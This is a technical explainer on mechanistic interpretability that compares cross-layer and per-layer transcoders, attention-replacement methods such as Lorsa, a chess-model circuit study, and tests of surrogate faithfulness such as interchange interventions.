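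The graph contains both routes. In the longer one, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for the word "capital" to promote "Austin". If the original model uses this route, replacing the Texas features with those for another state should change the answer to that state's capital.

Lindsey and colleagues found features for California by tracing the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". When they ran the original model on the Dallas prompt with the Texas features suppressed and the California ones activated, it answered "Sacramento".

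This result shows that the original model represents the state as an intermediate step and that later layers can use this step to choose a capital. A direct association between Dallas and Austin could not produce "Sacramento". The graph's construction does not guarantee the result, because the local replacement model matches the original only on the undisturbed prompt, and the new answer came from the original's later layers. The experiment does not show how much each route contributes to the normal answer, or that every edge in the graph is correct.

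Other interventions confirm a graph only in part. Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "calc: 36+59=" with 95, and the graph has separate paths for the last digit and the approximate size of the sum. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the answer changed to 98. The tens digit stayed the same, and the last digit was what 9 + 9 would give. By the same rule, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should give 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. The two paths seem to be separate, but doubling the remaining digit doesn't reliably predict the last digit of the answer.

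These are also selected cases. Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successes reveal only a small part of what the model does. Testing a CLT on a mechanism researchers already understand avoids some of this selection. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism* reports such a test and finds that CLTs could recover much of the interesting structure with little guidance, but it also reports hints that different sparse surrogates may break the same computation into different parts.

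## When per-layer and cross-layer replacements give different explanations

Per-layer transcoders (PLTs) and a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) replace the same MLPs and must match the same outputs, but they can explain the same answer differently. A CLT feature can write to many layers, so a single feature can represent a signal that several layers only strengthen. It can also represent two or more distinct steps, and then the explanation leaves out part of what the original model does.

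### Copenhagen and Denmark

Ameisen and colleagues noticed both effects in one of their example prompts, "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". The PLT graph contains a path of length 7 made entirely of Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The CLT graph replaces the whole chain with Copenhagen features at layer 1 only. On a capital-city analogy, the average path from the prompt to the answer had length 2.3 with the CLT and 3.7 with PLTs.

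Shorter paths are easier to read. They are also less fragile, because one missing feature in a long chain stops a researcher from tracing it any further back. But in the PLT graph, the Copenhagen features also activate a Denmark feature, which then reinforces them in turn. The CLT graph doesn't show this. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if the original model works this way too, the CLT is mechanistically unfaithful here.

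Shorter paths also raise the replacement score, because errors reduce it at every step. On another prompt, the CLT and the PLTs had nearly the same completeness (0.80 and 0.78) but very different replacement scores (0.61 and 0.37). Raising completeness to the power of the path lengths from the analogy roughly predicts these scores (0.60 and 0.40). The calculation mixes two prompts, but it suggests that most of the CLT's advantage came from having fewer steps. The score would rise just as much if the CLT had skipped steps the model really takes.

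### A toy network with known steps

Lange, Dearstyne and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, built a network by hand so that they would know its steps in advance. It computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d). Each input is 1 for true or −1 for false, and XOR is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The first layer has four neurons:

e = ReLU(a − b − 1)

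f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1)

h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

The second layer has one:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

If a and b differ, either e or f is 1, and if they are the same, both are 0. The neurons g and h do the same for c and d. The values of e, f, g and h add up to 2 only when both XORs are true, so i is 1 in that case and 0 otherwise. Each of the nine values has its own direction in the residual stream.

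Lange and colleagues trained a CLT and a pair of PLTs on all 16 possible inputs. Both replacements reconstructed the two layers' outputs perfectly. The second PLT reads e, f, g and h, and is active only when the whole expression is true, like the original neuron. The CLT's second-layer features are never active. Instead, it uses eight first-layer features as a lookup table. Four of them each detect one of the four inputs that make the expression true, and write the correct outputs for both layers. The other four each detect that one of the XORs is false, and cancel the corresponding outputs.

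A graph based on this CLT would show the inputs determining i directly, although in the original network they affect i only through e, f, g and h.

A lookup table is practical here because there are few cases. An AND of n XORs is true for 2ⁿ inputs. The original design would need 2n + 1 neurons, while a table with one feature for each true case would need 2ⁿ features. Two XORs would need 5 neurons or 4 features, but ten would need 21 neurons or 1,024 features. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that such shortcuts may be infeasible in larger problems. The size of the table could be why the CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku kept Texas as a step between Dallas and Austin, since the same Texas features can serve many cities and questions.

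### Why the sparsity penalty rewards the shortcut

The CLT's penalty depends on the length of all of a feature's decoder vectors joined end to end. If a feature writes to N layers with vectors of length r, the joined vector has length

√(r² + r² + … + r²) = r√N

If N separate features each write one vector of length r, the lengths add up to Nr. Writing one such vector to each of nine layers counts as 3r for a single feature and 9r for nine separate features.

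The tanh in Anthropic's penalty widens the gap. Suppose that a feature with one decoder vector gives tanh an input of 1. Leaving out the constant λ, the costs are:

| | Input to tanh | Total penalty |
|---|---|---|
| One feature writing to one layer | 1 | 0.762 |
| One feature writing to nine layers | 3 | 0.995 |
| Nine features writing to one layer each | 1 for each feature | 6.854 |

Eight extra decoder vectors increase the penalty by about 31%, while eight extra features make it nine times as large. TopK training limits only the number of active features, so extra decoder vectors don't count toward the limit.

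The reconstruction loss does not correct this. It requires the right output at every layer, but a CLT can produce the second layer's output without using the first layer's result. A PLT cannot skip a layer in this way, because it has to compute each layer's output from that layer's own input. It can still use the wrong method within a layer, as in Olah's example of a memorised data point.

### Depth collapse in language models

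Lange and colleagues call this shift of computation into early features *depth collapse*. They looked for it in GPT-2 small by training a CLT and PLTs with 10,000 features per layer, aiming for about 12–15 active in each layer. In the CLT, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers. In the PLTs, which they also trained jointly, each layer had a similar number of active features.

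They then compared existing surrogates for Gemma 2 2B on dozens of prompts, adding up the positive contributions to the model's top prediction layer by layer. With PLTs, the total grew steadily with depth, whereas with the CLT nearly all of it came from features in the first two layers.

The Gemma result is weaker evidence because the two surrogates came from different projects and may have differed in more than their design. The measure also assigns a CLT feature's whole contribution to the layer where the feature reads its input, even if it writes mostly to much later layers. The total would therefore shift towards early layers even if the CLT had only merged repeated features, which is what it is meant to do.

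CLT features usually write mostly to layers after the one they read. Shabalin and Piotrowski measured the share of each feature's squared decoder length that goes to these later layers. In CLTs for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, the share was generally above 0.8. A feature that wrote equally to its own layer and seven later ones would score 0.875. Some late-layer features that detect the same thing as a single neuron scored around 0.5, although the neuron writes only to its own layer.

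However, the length of a feature's decoder vectors is an imperfect guide to what the feature does. *fmxcoders* examines crosscoders, a related design in which each feature can also read from several layers. It reports that their decoder lengths were spread evenly across layers, although on average only one or two layers effectively drove each feature's activation.

Other CLTs show a milder pattern than the one for GPT-2. Zhuo and colleagues let a CLT for Qwen3-8B divide 360 active features per token freely among 36 layers. Layer 16 got the most (14.4), layer 3 got 13.8, and the last layer got 0.9. From layer 5 to layer 27, the number of features a layer got had a correlation of 0.85 with how hard that layer was to reconstruct. The first few layers got more features than their difficulty would suggest, and the last layers got fewer. Like Lange and colleagues, Zhuo and colleagues attribute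 this to early features being able to write to all later layers with little extra penalty.

Goodfire's CLT for GPT-2 small also kept important features in later layers. On the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", the feature that most strongly promoted the answer 18 was in layer 8 of 12. The degree of depth collapse therefore seems to depend on the particular CLT and perhaps on the prompt.

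### The MIT licence

The sharpest disagreement concerns a text that Gemma 2 2B appears to have memorised. The MIT licence, which covers a great deal of open-source software, lets people "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell" copies. Lange and colleagues traced how the model predicts "sell" and got two different explanations:

| | PLTs | CLT |
|---|---|---|
| Important features | Some promote forms of "sell", and others respond to lists of present-tense verbs and promote more such verbs | One promotes forms of "sell", and another is active at the commas in this particular list |
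| What activates them | The verbs in the list, the phrase "and/or", and signs of a software licence | Mainly features in the first two layers that identify single tokens or are active on nearly any text |
| Explanation | General grammar plus a memorised correction | Pure lookup |

Lange and colleagues tested the PLT features for verb lists on 20 prompts containing lists of present-tense verbs and 20 control prompts without them, all written by a language model. The features were active in the expected places in 11 of the prompts with verb lists and in none of the controls. When they steered the model against these features, it predicted "selling" instead of "sell". They then wrote a fictional licence with its own list of verbs, and the same intervention shifted the predictions towards forms such as "publishing". They could not find a counterpart to these features in the CLT.

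These results are good evidence that the features are not specific to the MIT licence, and that the model's later layers can use them to choose the form of a verb. If so, an explanation based only on memorised text leaves out the features' more general role. But the features did not activate on 9 of the 20 lists, so "lists of present-tense verbs" does not fully describe what activates them. Steering doesn't show how much the model relies on these features when it recites the licence normally.

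### No ground truth for Gemma

Lange and colleagues accept that the CLT could be right, in which case Gemma looks up the next word of the licence and the intermediate step is an artifact of the PLTs. PLTs are not a reliable standard for judging CLTs, because Shabalin and Piotrowski found that many PLT features change from one training run to the next and match the original MLP's Jacobian poorly.

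One commenter objected that the CLT might simply have missed a feature in this case. Lange replied that the training loss encourages CLTs to miss features in the middle layers, and that the team was working on more case studies. Lange added that CLTs fail on memorised sequences, which the team could not yet explain. The licence may therefore be an unusually hard test for a CLT, and the CLT's graph may be wrong for a reason unrelated to depth collapse.

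The "greater-than" task in GPT-2 small is a better check because its mechanism is partly known. Some of the original MLP neurons promote years after the starting year and suppress earlier ones, and they do this for many starting years. Some of Goodfire's CLT features were much narrower. One affected the prediction only when the starting year was between 06 and 14, and promoted years from about 10 to 30. Others promoted large numbers almost regardless of the starting year, and one promoted even numbers after odd ones. But Goodfire chose the features from the graph for a single prompt, with 1711 as the starting year, which partly explains why they centre on low numbers. It is also unclear whether the CLT skipped a step.

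*The Circuits Research Landscape* (Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) reports a graph for Gemma 2 2B with the same two routes from Dallas to Austin as in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one through Texas and one direct. The graph alone can't show whether the model itself uses the direct route or the surrogate introduced it.

### Does a skipped step matter if the outputs agree?

Another commenter cared about unfaithfulness only if it led to wrong predictions on new kinds of input, and suggested testing the toy CLT on values other than 1 and −1. For example, with a = 1, b = −0.5, c = 1 and d = −1, the original network has e = 0.5 and g = 1, so i is 0.5. The CLT was fitted only to the 16 original inputs, so it need not get this case right. Running both surrogates on such inputs would show whether the PLTs generalise better.

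Lange agreed that the test would be useful but considers faithfulness a stronger requirement, because two different methods of multiplication can give the same answer every time, as can the two sorting algorithms described earlier.

This disagreement matters when the question is about the steps a model takes. Someone who wants to know whether the model calculates an answer or recalls it needs a surrogate that keeps the intermediate results. A lookup table may be enough if the goal is only to predict the model's answers, as long as it covers the inputs that will come up.

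### Breaking the handoff between layers

To test directly whether a CLT has merged distinct steps, Lange and colleagues propose blocking the information that passes from one layer to the next and checking whether the original model's behavior changes.

In the toy network, suppose a = 1, b = −1, c = 1 and d = −1. Then e, g and i are all 1. If we set e to 0 after the first layer, the original network computes i = ReLU(1 − 1) = 0. In the CLT, a first-layer feature has already supplied the output i = 1, so removing e changes nothing as long as the second-layer features stay inactive. This difference shows that the CLT skips the step of computing i from e and g.

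The test is much harder in a language model because researchers first have to find the direction that carries the intermediate result, and later layers may compensate when they block it. A positive result can also be ambiguous. In the Copenhagen example, each feature in the chain helps activate the next, so blocking one link could weaken the signal even if every layer only amplifies it. Lange and colleagues therefore suggest also checking whether the later layer writes in a different direction from the earlier one. If so, the later layer has probably computed something new.

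Constrained patching, the method Ameisen and colleagues use to intervene on CLT features, can miss the problem because it holds the MLP outputs in the patched layers fixed. Suppose we use it in the toy network to remove the CLT feature that detects a true case, and patch both layers. The patch itself sets i to 0, as the CLT predicts. The second layer can't respond to e, f, g and h, so the test doesn't reveal that the CLT is unfaithful.

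### Changing the penalty or the span

Lange and colleagues' preferred remedy is to add up the lengths of a feature's decoder vectors instead of joining the vectors and taking the length of the result. A feature that writes to nine layers with a vector of length r in each would then count as 9r instead of 3r. An earlier crosscoder design in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread used this kind of penalty, multiplying the sum by the feature's activation.

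Jakob Hansen tried the change while training CLTs for Qwen 3 models and saw little difference in how active features were spread across layers. This may be because Hansen seems to have kept the sum inside a single tanh, which levels off at 1. In the example above, the change would raise the penalty for a feature that writes to nine layers only from 0.995 to almost exactly 1, far below the 6.854 for nine features. Applying tanh to each layer's decoder vector separately would make the two penalties equal. Hansen suggests adding another loss term that penalises decoder lengths directly.

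However, if a stricter penalty makes writing to nine layers count as much as nine features, it leaves little incentive to merge even features that really do repeat. Lange and colleagues suspect that a CLT cannot fully avoid this trade-off, because a feature that persists through ten layers can look the same as a shortcut past them.

Another proposal is to limit a feature's span, for example to five layers. A span of one layer gives ordinary PLTs, and an unlimited span gives a CLT. Limiting the span also reduces the compute needed for training. For a model with 80 layers, a full CLT needs 3,240 decoder matrices, while a span of five needs about 400. A limited span would rule out the longest shortcuts, but a CLT could still merge steps within the span, and even a span of two would allow the shortcut in the toy network. Lange and colleagues had not tested the idea, and it seems no one has published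 a test yet.

Researchers could also force the CLT to use its features more evenly across layers. Zhuo and colleagues found that a version with the same number of active features in every layer had only a slightly higher reconstruction error than their preferred version. But they did not test whether the even version skips fewer steps, and its early features could still write to every later layer. Lange and colleagues warn that such a rule could create spurious features in layers that do little computation.

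Until a remedy has better support, researchers can check an explanation by comparing the two kinds of surrogate on the same prompt. On GPT-2, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues found that per-layer transcoders had lower replacement scores than cross-layer transcoders with about the same number of parameters, but not dramatically lower. If the two graphs disagree about an intermediate step, researchers can test that step in the original model.

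## Replacing attention as well as MLPs

Transcoder graphs show what information moves between tokens, but not why the model attends to one token rather than another. Some tasks depend mostly on attending to the right token. Researchers have therefore begun to decompose attention too, and must decide where to cut inside an attention layer.

### Where a head attends and what it copies

Take a token at position q and an earlier token at position k, with residual stream vectors x_q and x_k. Leaving out scaling and position, an attention head computes

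score(q, k) = x_qᵀ W_QK x_k

weight(q, k) = softmax of the scores over all k

output(q) = Σ_k weight(q, k) × W_OV x_k

The matrix W_QK combines two maps, one that turns x_q into a *query* and one that turns x_k into a *key*. The score is the dot product of the query and the key. The softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. This half of the head, called the QK circuit, determines which tokens the head attends to, while the OV circuit, W_OV, determines what the head copies from them.

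Freezing the attention patterns turns every attention weight into a constant, so the graph covers the OV circuit but leaves out the QK circuit. Ameisen and colleagues describe two prompts for which this omission made their graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku almost useless.

In one example, the model completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph has edges running directly from features for "Sally" to the answer, so it shows only that the model said "Sally" because the word appeared earlier. It doesn't explain why the model chose "Sally" over other earlier words, such as "visiting". "Sally" is the right word because it followed "Aunt" the first time, and the first "Aunt" affects the answer through the attention weights, where the graph has no edges. Researchers had already explained the same behavior in tiny attention-only models, where *induction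 heads* find an earlier copy of the current token and repeat what came after it. Ameisen and colleagues admit that their method might count as a regression here.

The other prompt asks when World War II ended and offers (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. In the graph, the answer "B" comes from a feature that is active on tokens after "(B)". This explains how the letter reached the output, but not how the model chose it over the other two, which is the only step that requires knowing when the war ended.

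### Tracing attention scores to pairs of features

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) returned to both prompts in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. If sparse features describe both vectors, with x_q = Σ aᵢfᵢ and x_k = Σ bⱼgⱼ, the score splits into a sum over pairs:

score(q, k) = Σᵢⱼ aᵢbⱼ (fᵢᵀ W_QK gⱼ)

Other terms account for biases and reconstruction errors. If 100 features are active on each side, there are 10,000 pairs, so researchers rank them and examine the largest.

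For "Aunt Sally", the pairs suggest two steps:

1. At the first "Sally", some heads attend to the token before it, because features for first names pair with features for titles such as "Aunt" and "Mr." These heads copy over the information that the previous token was "Aunt".
2. At the second "Aunt", other heads attend to "Sally". They favor names in general, and names of aunts and uncles in particular.

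To test the second step, Kamath and colleagues removed the features for names of aunts and uncles from the keys of the relevant heads, which were about 3–10% of all heads. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts instead. The intervention changed only the attention scores, so it tested what the earlier graph left out. When they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, they could get the same effect by intervening on fewer than half as many heads. Other heads had probably been compensating, as in the experiments on self-repair.

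On the multiple-choice question, the heads that carry the letter attend to tokens with "correct answer" features, and more strongly when the context calls for a multiple-choice answer. Experiments that moved these features between options supported this account. But when Kamath and colleagues tried to trace how the model identifies 1945 as correct, they could not see the inputs from other tokens because of error nodes.

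A graph that adds up all the heads can also hide which head carried a signal. Claude 3.5 Haiku says yes when asked whether a banana is yellow and no when asked whether it is red. In both cases, fairly generic features on the word "banana" feed the answer, and they don't make it clear why the answers differ. The answers differ because one group of heads attends from the color to "banana" when the two fit, and another group does so when they clash. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the queries of these heads changed the answer from yes to no.

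The method explains scores better than it explains attention weights. A token gets a large weight only if it outscores the others, and Kamath and colleagues have no automatic way to find the features that kept the other scores low.

They also had to change the cut, because they wanted to know which heads carried each edge and transcoder features can be many layers apart. With 10 heads per layer and two features five attention layers apart, a signal can pass through any head or bypass them all at each layer, which gives 11⁵, or about 160,000, routes. They tried adding surrogates for the attention layers, and separately SAEs on the attention outputs, but errors built up across layers until error nodes dominated the graphs. They settled on SAEs for the residual stream at every layer. This keeps each edge within one layer, but it puts the original MLPs back between the features, so an edge through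 an MLP may hold only for the prompt being studied.

### Simplifying the keys and queries of one head

A researcher who wants to understand a single attention head can replace much less of the network. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2024) replaced only the keys and queries of one head and left its values and the rest of the network unchanged.

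They trained a two-layer transformer, with one head per layer, to predict the type of each closing bracket in sequences of nested brackets. The sequences used 20 types of bracket, nested up to 10 deep. The first layer appears to compute the nesting depth at each position. The head in the second layer then uses depth to attend to the most recent unclosed bracket.

Friedman and colleagues simplified this second head by keeping only the directions along which its keys and queries varied most in 1,000 training sequences. When they kept 4 of the original 32 dimensions, the simplified model's predictions matched the original's nearly 100% of the time on familiar structures, where brackets open and close in an order seen in training but are of different types. On new structures, the original model was still almost perfect, but the simplified one often disagreed with it. Replacing each key and query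 with the nearest of a few cluster centers caused a similar drop in agreement from familiar to new structures.

The simplified keys and queries mainly kept coarse information, such as whether the depth is odd or even, so a bracket at depth 3 looks much like one at depth 5. This may rarely matter on familiar structures, but on new ones the simplified head tended to attend to a bracket whose depth was wrong by an even number. The 1,000 sequences may not have included cases that need finer distinctions, in which case more varied data would help. But a feature can be essential for some inputs even if it accounts for little of the variance, and a method that keeps only the directions with the most variance may drop it regardless of the data.

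Another simplification, *one-hot attention*, puts all the weight on the highest-scoring token. It doesn't have to be fitted to data, and it matched the original on both familiar and new structures. But on sequences nested more deeply than any in training, it was slightly more accurate than the original, which got about 75% right. At these depths the original head often gives the correct bracket the highest score but also spreads some weight over others, and one-hot attention removes this source of error. Someone who used the one-hot version to judge the original model would therefore overestimate its accuracy, whereas the four-dimensional version would lead them to underestimate it.

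The same problem appeared in four-layer models trained to predict the next character of Java code. Friedman and colleagues simplified one head at a time and measured agreement with the original model only on characters that the original predicted correctly. Agreement was consistently higher on Java than on JavaScript, PHP and Go, though deeper nesting in Java caused no clear gap. The drop was small for spaces and keywords, which depend mostly on nearby text, and larger for closing brackets and repeated names. For repeated names, simplifying one head that behaves like an induction head reduced agreement to 75% on Java and to as little as 61% on an unfamiliar language.

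Replacing only a small segment therefore does not guarantee a faithful surrogate. Even a surrogate for part of one head may match the original closely on the data used to fit it but not on other data. These models were small, and Friedman and colleagues expect that simplifying a whole circuit at once could make the mismatch worse.

### Computations spread over several heads

Friedman and colleagues' bracket model had only one head per layer. In models with more heads per layer, a single head may be the wrong thing to replace, because a computation can be spread across several heads, each of which may also contribute to other computations. Researchers call this *attention superposition*, by analogy with superposition in MLP neurons.

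In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues tested for attention superposition in an 18-layer model using *multitoken transcoders*. These are surrogates for an attention layer in which each feature moves between tokens using its own mixture of the original heads' attention patterns. When they restricted each feature to a single head, the surrogate usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error. The restricted features were also harder to interpret and more often connected tokens that seemed unrelated. Jermyn and colleagues call these results preliminary and a moderate reason to believe in attention superposition.

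Parameter decomposition, which splits the original weights into simple pieces, gives more direct evidence. In their four-layer model, Bushnaq and colleagues found that most pieces of the query and key matrices had some weight in every head of a layer. The method lets pieces extend across heads, so this alone is weak evidence. They therefore looked at particular behaviors.

One head in the model puts about 60% of its attention on the previous token, so it would usually be called a previous-token head. Several other heads in the layer also attend to recent tokens. Bushnaq and colleagues traced this shared behavior to one query piece and one key piece, each important on more than 96% of tokens. Removing the query piece sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in all the heads that had attended strongly to them, while removing any other query piece had no distinguishable effect.

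The same query piece also works with a key piece that responds to punctuation, line breaks and a few common words. Together they direct attention to earlier boundaries in the text, at short range in some heads and long range in others. Because the previous-token head also takes part in this, a surrogate for that head alone would contain parts of at least two computations, and the rest of each would remain in the original heads.

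However, the heads appear to read mostly different information from the tokens they attend to, which suggests they are not duplicates, though Bushnaq and colleagues consider this evidence weak. Perhaps the heads share a rule for where to attend so that together they can move more information than one head could. In that case, a cut around one head might capture what it copies fairly well but misrepresent how the model computes its attention pattern.

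### Sparse replacement layers for attention

These results favor replacing a whole attention layer and letting training find the units. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach with *low-rank sparse attention* (Lorsa), a surrogate that does for an attention layer roughly what a transcoder does for an MLP. Lorsa reads the layer's input at every token and is trained locally to reproduce the layer's output.

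A Lorsa layer has thousands of heads, and each one reads a single number from every token and writes in a single direction. The activation of head h at position i is

zᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ (v · xⱼ)

where Aᵢⱼ is the head's attention weight from position i to position j, and v is the direction it reads. Only the K heads with the largest activations contribute to the output. The separate terms of the sum show which earlier tokens activated the head.

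In Pythia-160M, about 6,000 Lorsa heads replaced the 12 original heads in each layer, with 64 active at each token. In Llama-3.1-8B, about 32,000 Lorsa heads replaced the 32 in each layer, with 128 active. Each surrogate had eight times as many weights as the layer it replaced. He et al. found that about a quarter of the learned heads corresponded to computations spread over several original heads. One of them, an induction head for the word "you", drew almost equally on two original heads.

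Lorsa heads were about as interpretable as SAE features by automated scoring. In 24 comparisons on Pythia, Lorsa scored higher in 6, lower in 3 and about the same in 15. Some heads had very specific roles. When Llama reads "36+62=", three heads bring the first number to the end of the prompt. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, one to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and one to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8, so together they identify 36.

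The QK circuit remains the weak point. He and colleagues wanted each head to have its own simple rule for where to attend, but the fit got much worse when they reduced the dimension of the queries and keys. So they kept the original dimension and made groups of heads share the same query and key weights, with 64 heads to a group in Pythia. Each group is built almost like one original head, with a sparse choice of what to copy. They also could not find Lorsa heads in different layers that work together through their queries and keys, as the heads in the "Aunt Sally" example do. Most of the Lorsa heads were inactive, which wastes much of the compute. Jermyn and colleagues had tried a wide attention surrogate and found some interpretable heads, but they could not solve the problems in training it.

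The OpenMOSS team at Fudan University replaces every attention layer with Lorsa and every MLP with a transcoder, and calls the result a *complete replacement model*. The team announced the method in February 2026, according to the page for its software package, *Llamascopium*. A public tool, described in Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*, draws graphs from such a model for Qwen3-1.7B. For each Lorsa head, it also lists the query and key features that contribute most to its attention, individually and in pairs. One graph can therefore show both where a head attends and what information it moves. Replacing attention as well as MLPs doubles the number of surrogates, and so the number of places where errors can enter.

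### A chess model with surrogates for every layer

*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* is the most detailed study of this kind. It examines BT4, a 15-layer network from the Leela Chess Zero project that plays at grandmaster level without searching ahead. Each of the network's 64 tokens represents a square of the board. A Lorsa replaces each attention layer, and a transcoder replaces each MLP. Each Lorsa and transcoder has 16,384 features, 30 of which are active per square.

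Every surrogate explained more than 60% of the variance and had an average error below 30% of the average size of the output. This error ratio is lower when a layer's output has a large constant part, because a surrogate can reproduce that part without using any information about the position. The Lorsas explained less variance in the middle layers, which the researchers attribute to more complex movement of information there. These figures measure each surrogate separately, not how well BT4 would play with all 30 in place.

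Three chess players rated how consistently each feature responded to the same thing, on a scale from 1 to 5. Transcoder features averaged 4.15, Lorsa features 3.73 and original MLP neurons 2.05. The players did not see which squares had activated each Lorsa feature, and seeing them might have raised the Lorsa score.

In the main case study, White can give checkmate at once by taking a pawn on h7 with the queen. BT4 gives this move a probability of only 28.8% and slightly prefers a pawn capture, at 35.8%. To find out why, the researchers used the surrogates to identify features and then changed those features in the original network:

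| Change | Probability of the checkmate |
|---|---|
| None | 28.8% |
| Copy the feature for "covered by an enemy rook" onto h7 | 9.3% |
| Take White's own pawn on g2 off the board | 91.7% |
| Leave the pawn there but remove the feature that detects it | 90.6% |

The rook result makes sense, since the queen's move would not be checkmate if a rook defended h7. The pawn result is more surprising, because the pawn on g2 has nothing to do with the checkmate. Removing the feature had nearly the same effect as removing the pawn, which is good evidence that the feature carries the relevant information.

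It is less clear why the pawn makes BT4 less likely to play the checkmate. The researchers suggest that the network gives too much weight to defense. When they removed the pawn feature, a feature for exchanging queens fell by 37%, which they interpret as BT4 treating its queen as unprotected and in need of a move. But changing that feature directly, by much more than 37%, raised the probability of the checkmate by at most 3.6 percentage points. Most of the 62-point effect must therefore pass through something else.

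The checkmate also depends on a white bishop on d3 that guards h7. Lorsa features in layers 1, 7 and 8 all carry this information from d3 to h7. Blocking that attention for all three lowered the probability of the checkmate only from 28.8% to 23.4%. Subtracting twice each feature's contribution lowered it to 0.7%, but this reverses the signal instead of removing it, so it is weak evidence of how much BT4 normally relies on these features.

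The bishop features suggest that even a whole attention layer can be too small a segment. Jermyn and colleagues found something similar in a language model, where one SAE trained on the values of two attention layers together needed about half as many active features as two separate SAEs did for the same error. The cross-layer version of Lorsa that He and colleagues propose for such cases could merge the three bishop features into one, but it might also merge steps that the network performs separately, as cross-layer transcoders can.

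## When a matching surrogate supports a claim about mechanism

The widest cut, around the whole network, cannot split a computation that several layers share, but it leaves only the outputs to compare.

### Matching a whole network's outputs

Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, trained a neural network to predict medical insurance costs, then fitted a linear surrogate to the network's predictions. The surrogate explained 92% of the variance in those predictions. But it explained only 67% of the variance in the actual costs, compared with 87% for the network and 78% for an ordinary linear model fitted directly to the costs.

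Part of this result is unavoidable, because no linear surrogate can beat the best linear model on the same data. The network's advantage came from the nonlinear part of its behavior, which accounted for little of the variance in its predictions. The drop from 78% to 67% is harder to explain. If the surrogate was the best linear fit and all the figures come from the same data, about 85% of the network's squared error must be a linear function of the inputs. A linear correction would then raise the network's score to 98%, which seems implausibly high, so the fitting or the choice of test data may have contributed to the drop.

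Eshbaugh also trained a network on Californian house prices, using only data from the middle 80% of the income range. The surrogate predicted prices much less accurately than the network in that range, but more accurately in the top 10%. Its fidelity did not reflect this reversal, because it explained about 65% of the variance in the network's predictions in both ranges.

A surrogate can also be another language model. Many researchers can use commercial models only through an interface that returns text and a few probabilities, so they study open models and hope that the findings carry over. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) tested this with eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families. The main test used 3,270 yes-or-no questions about short passages. For each pair of models, they measured agreement as r², the share of variance in one model's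 values explained by a linear function of the other's.

| What they compared | Models | Median r² |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds of the two answers | All 11 | 0.718 |
| Change in log-odds after deleting one sentence | All 11 | 0.451 |
| Change in log-odds after deleting one word | All 11 | 0.168 |
| Average attention to each part of the prompt | 5 open models | 0.904 |
| Size of the change in the final activations after a deletion | 5 open models | 0.843 |
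| How far that change points towards one of the answers | 5 open models | 0.201 |

Agreement at one level poorly predicted agreement at the next. The models attended to much the same text, but one model's attention explained only about 0.2% of the variance in another model's responses to deleted sentences. Across all the benchmarks, the models' predictions agreed more closely than their responses to deletions in 360 of 385 comparisons.

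However, much of the agreement in predictions came from both models choosing the same answer. Among questions whose correct answer was yes, the median r² was 0.498 for predictions and 0.428 for deletions. When Chlenski and colleagues kept only the questions that both models got right, the median fell to 0.214 for predictions and rose to 0.559 for deletions.

As a surrogate for GPT-4o, Qwen 2.5-14B identified the sentence that most influenced GPT-4o in 82% of the prompts where one sentence strongly supported the answer, but in only 47% of the rest. Choosing the sentence by word overlap would have succeeded in 63% of the strongly supported cases. Qwen's confidence in its answer did not help identify the prompts where it was a good surrogate. Even a perfect score would show only that the two models rely on the same sentences, not that they process them the same way.

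### Swapping intermediate values

To test an intermediate step, researchers need access to the network between that step and the next. *Causal abstraction* makes the test precise. A researcher proposes a simple algorithm with intermediate variables, and a map that specifies which part of the network holds each variable. The test, called an *interchange intervention*, uses two inputs:

1. Run the network on the first input (the base) and on the second (the source).
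2. Take the part that is supposed to hold the variable from the source run, put it into the base run, and let the network finish.
3. Make the same swap in the algorithm and compare the outputs.

Suppose two networks each add three numbers, a, b and c, and the proposed algorithm computes s = a + b and then adds c. Network 1 has a neuron that computes a + b. Network 2 computes b + c in a neuron and then adds a. The base input is (1, 2, 3) and the source input is (4, 5, 9).

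| | Value in the base run | Value in the source run | Output after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm, s = a + b | 3 | 9 | 9 + 3 = 12 |
| Network 1, neuron a + b | 3 | 9 | 9 + 3 = 12 |
| Network 2, neuron b + c | 5 | 14 | 1 + 14 = 15 |

Both networks always return the correct sum, so comparing their outputs cannot distinguish them. But the swap shows that the neuron in Network 2 does not hold s. The experiment that changed Claude 3.5 Haiku's answer from Austin to Sacramento works in much the same way.

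*Interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of swaps in which the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts. Few studies reach 100%. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) write in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that a score of 100% means the algorithm faithfully describes the network under the interventions tested.

*Probing*, which trains a small model to read a variable from the activations, is a weaker test. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) points out that probing can give identical scores for different mechanisms. The activations may contain information that the network doesn't use.

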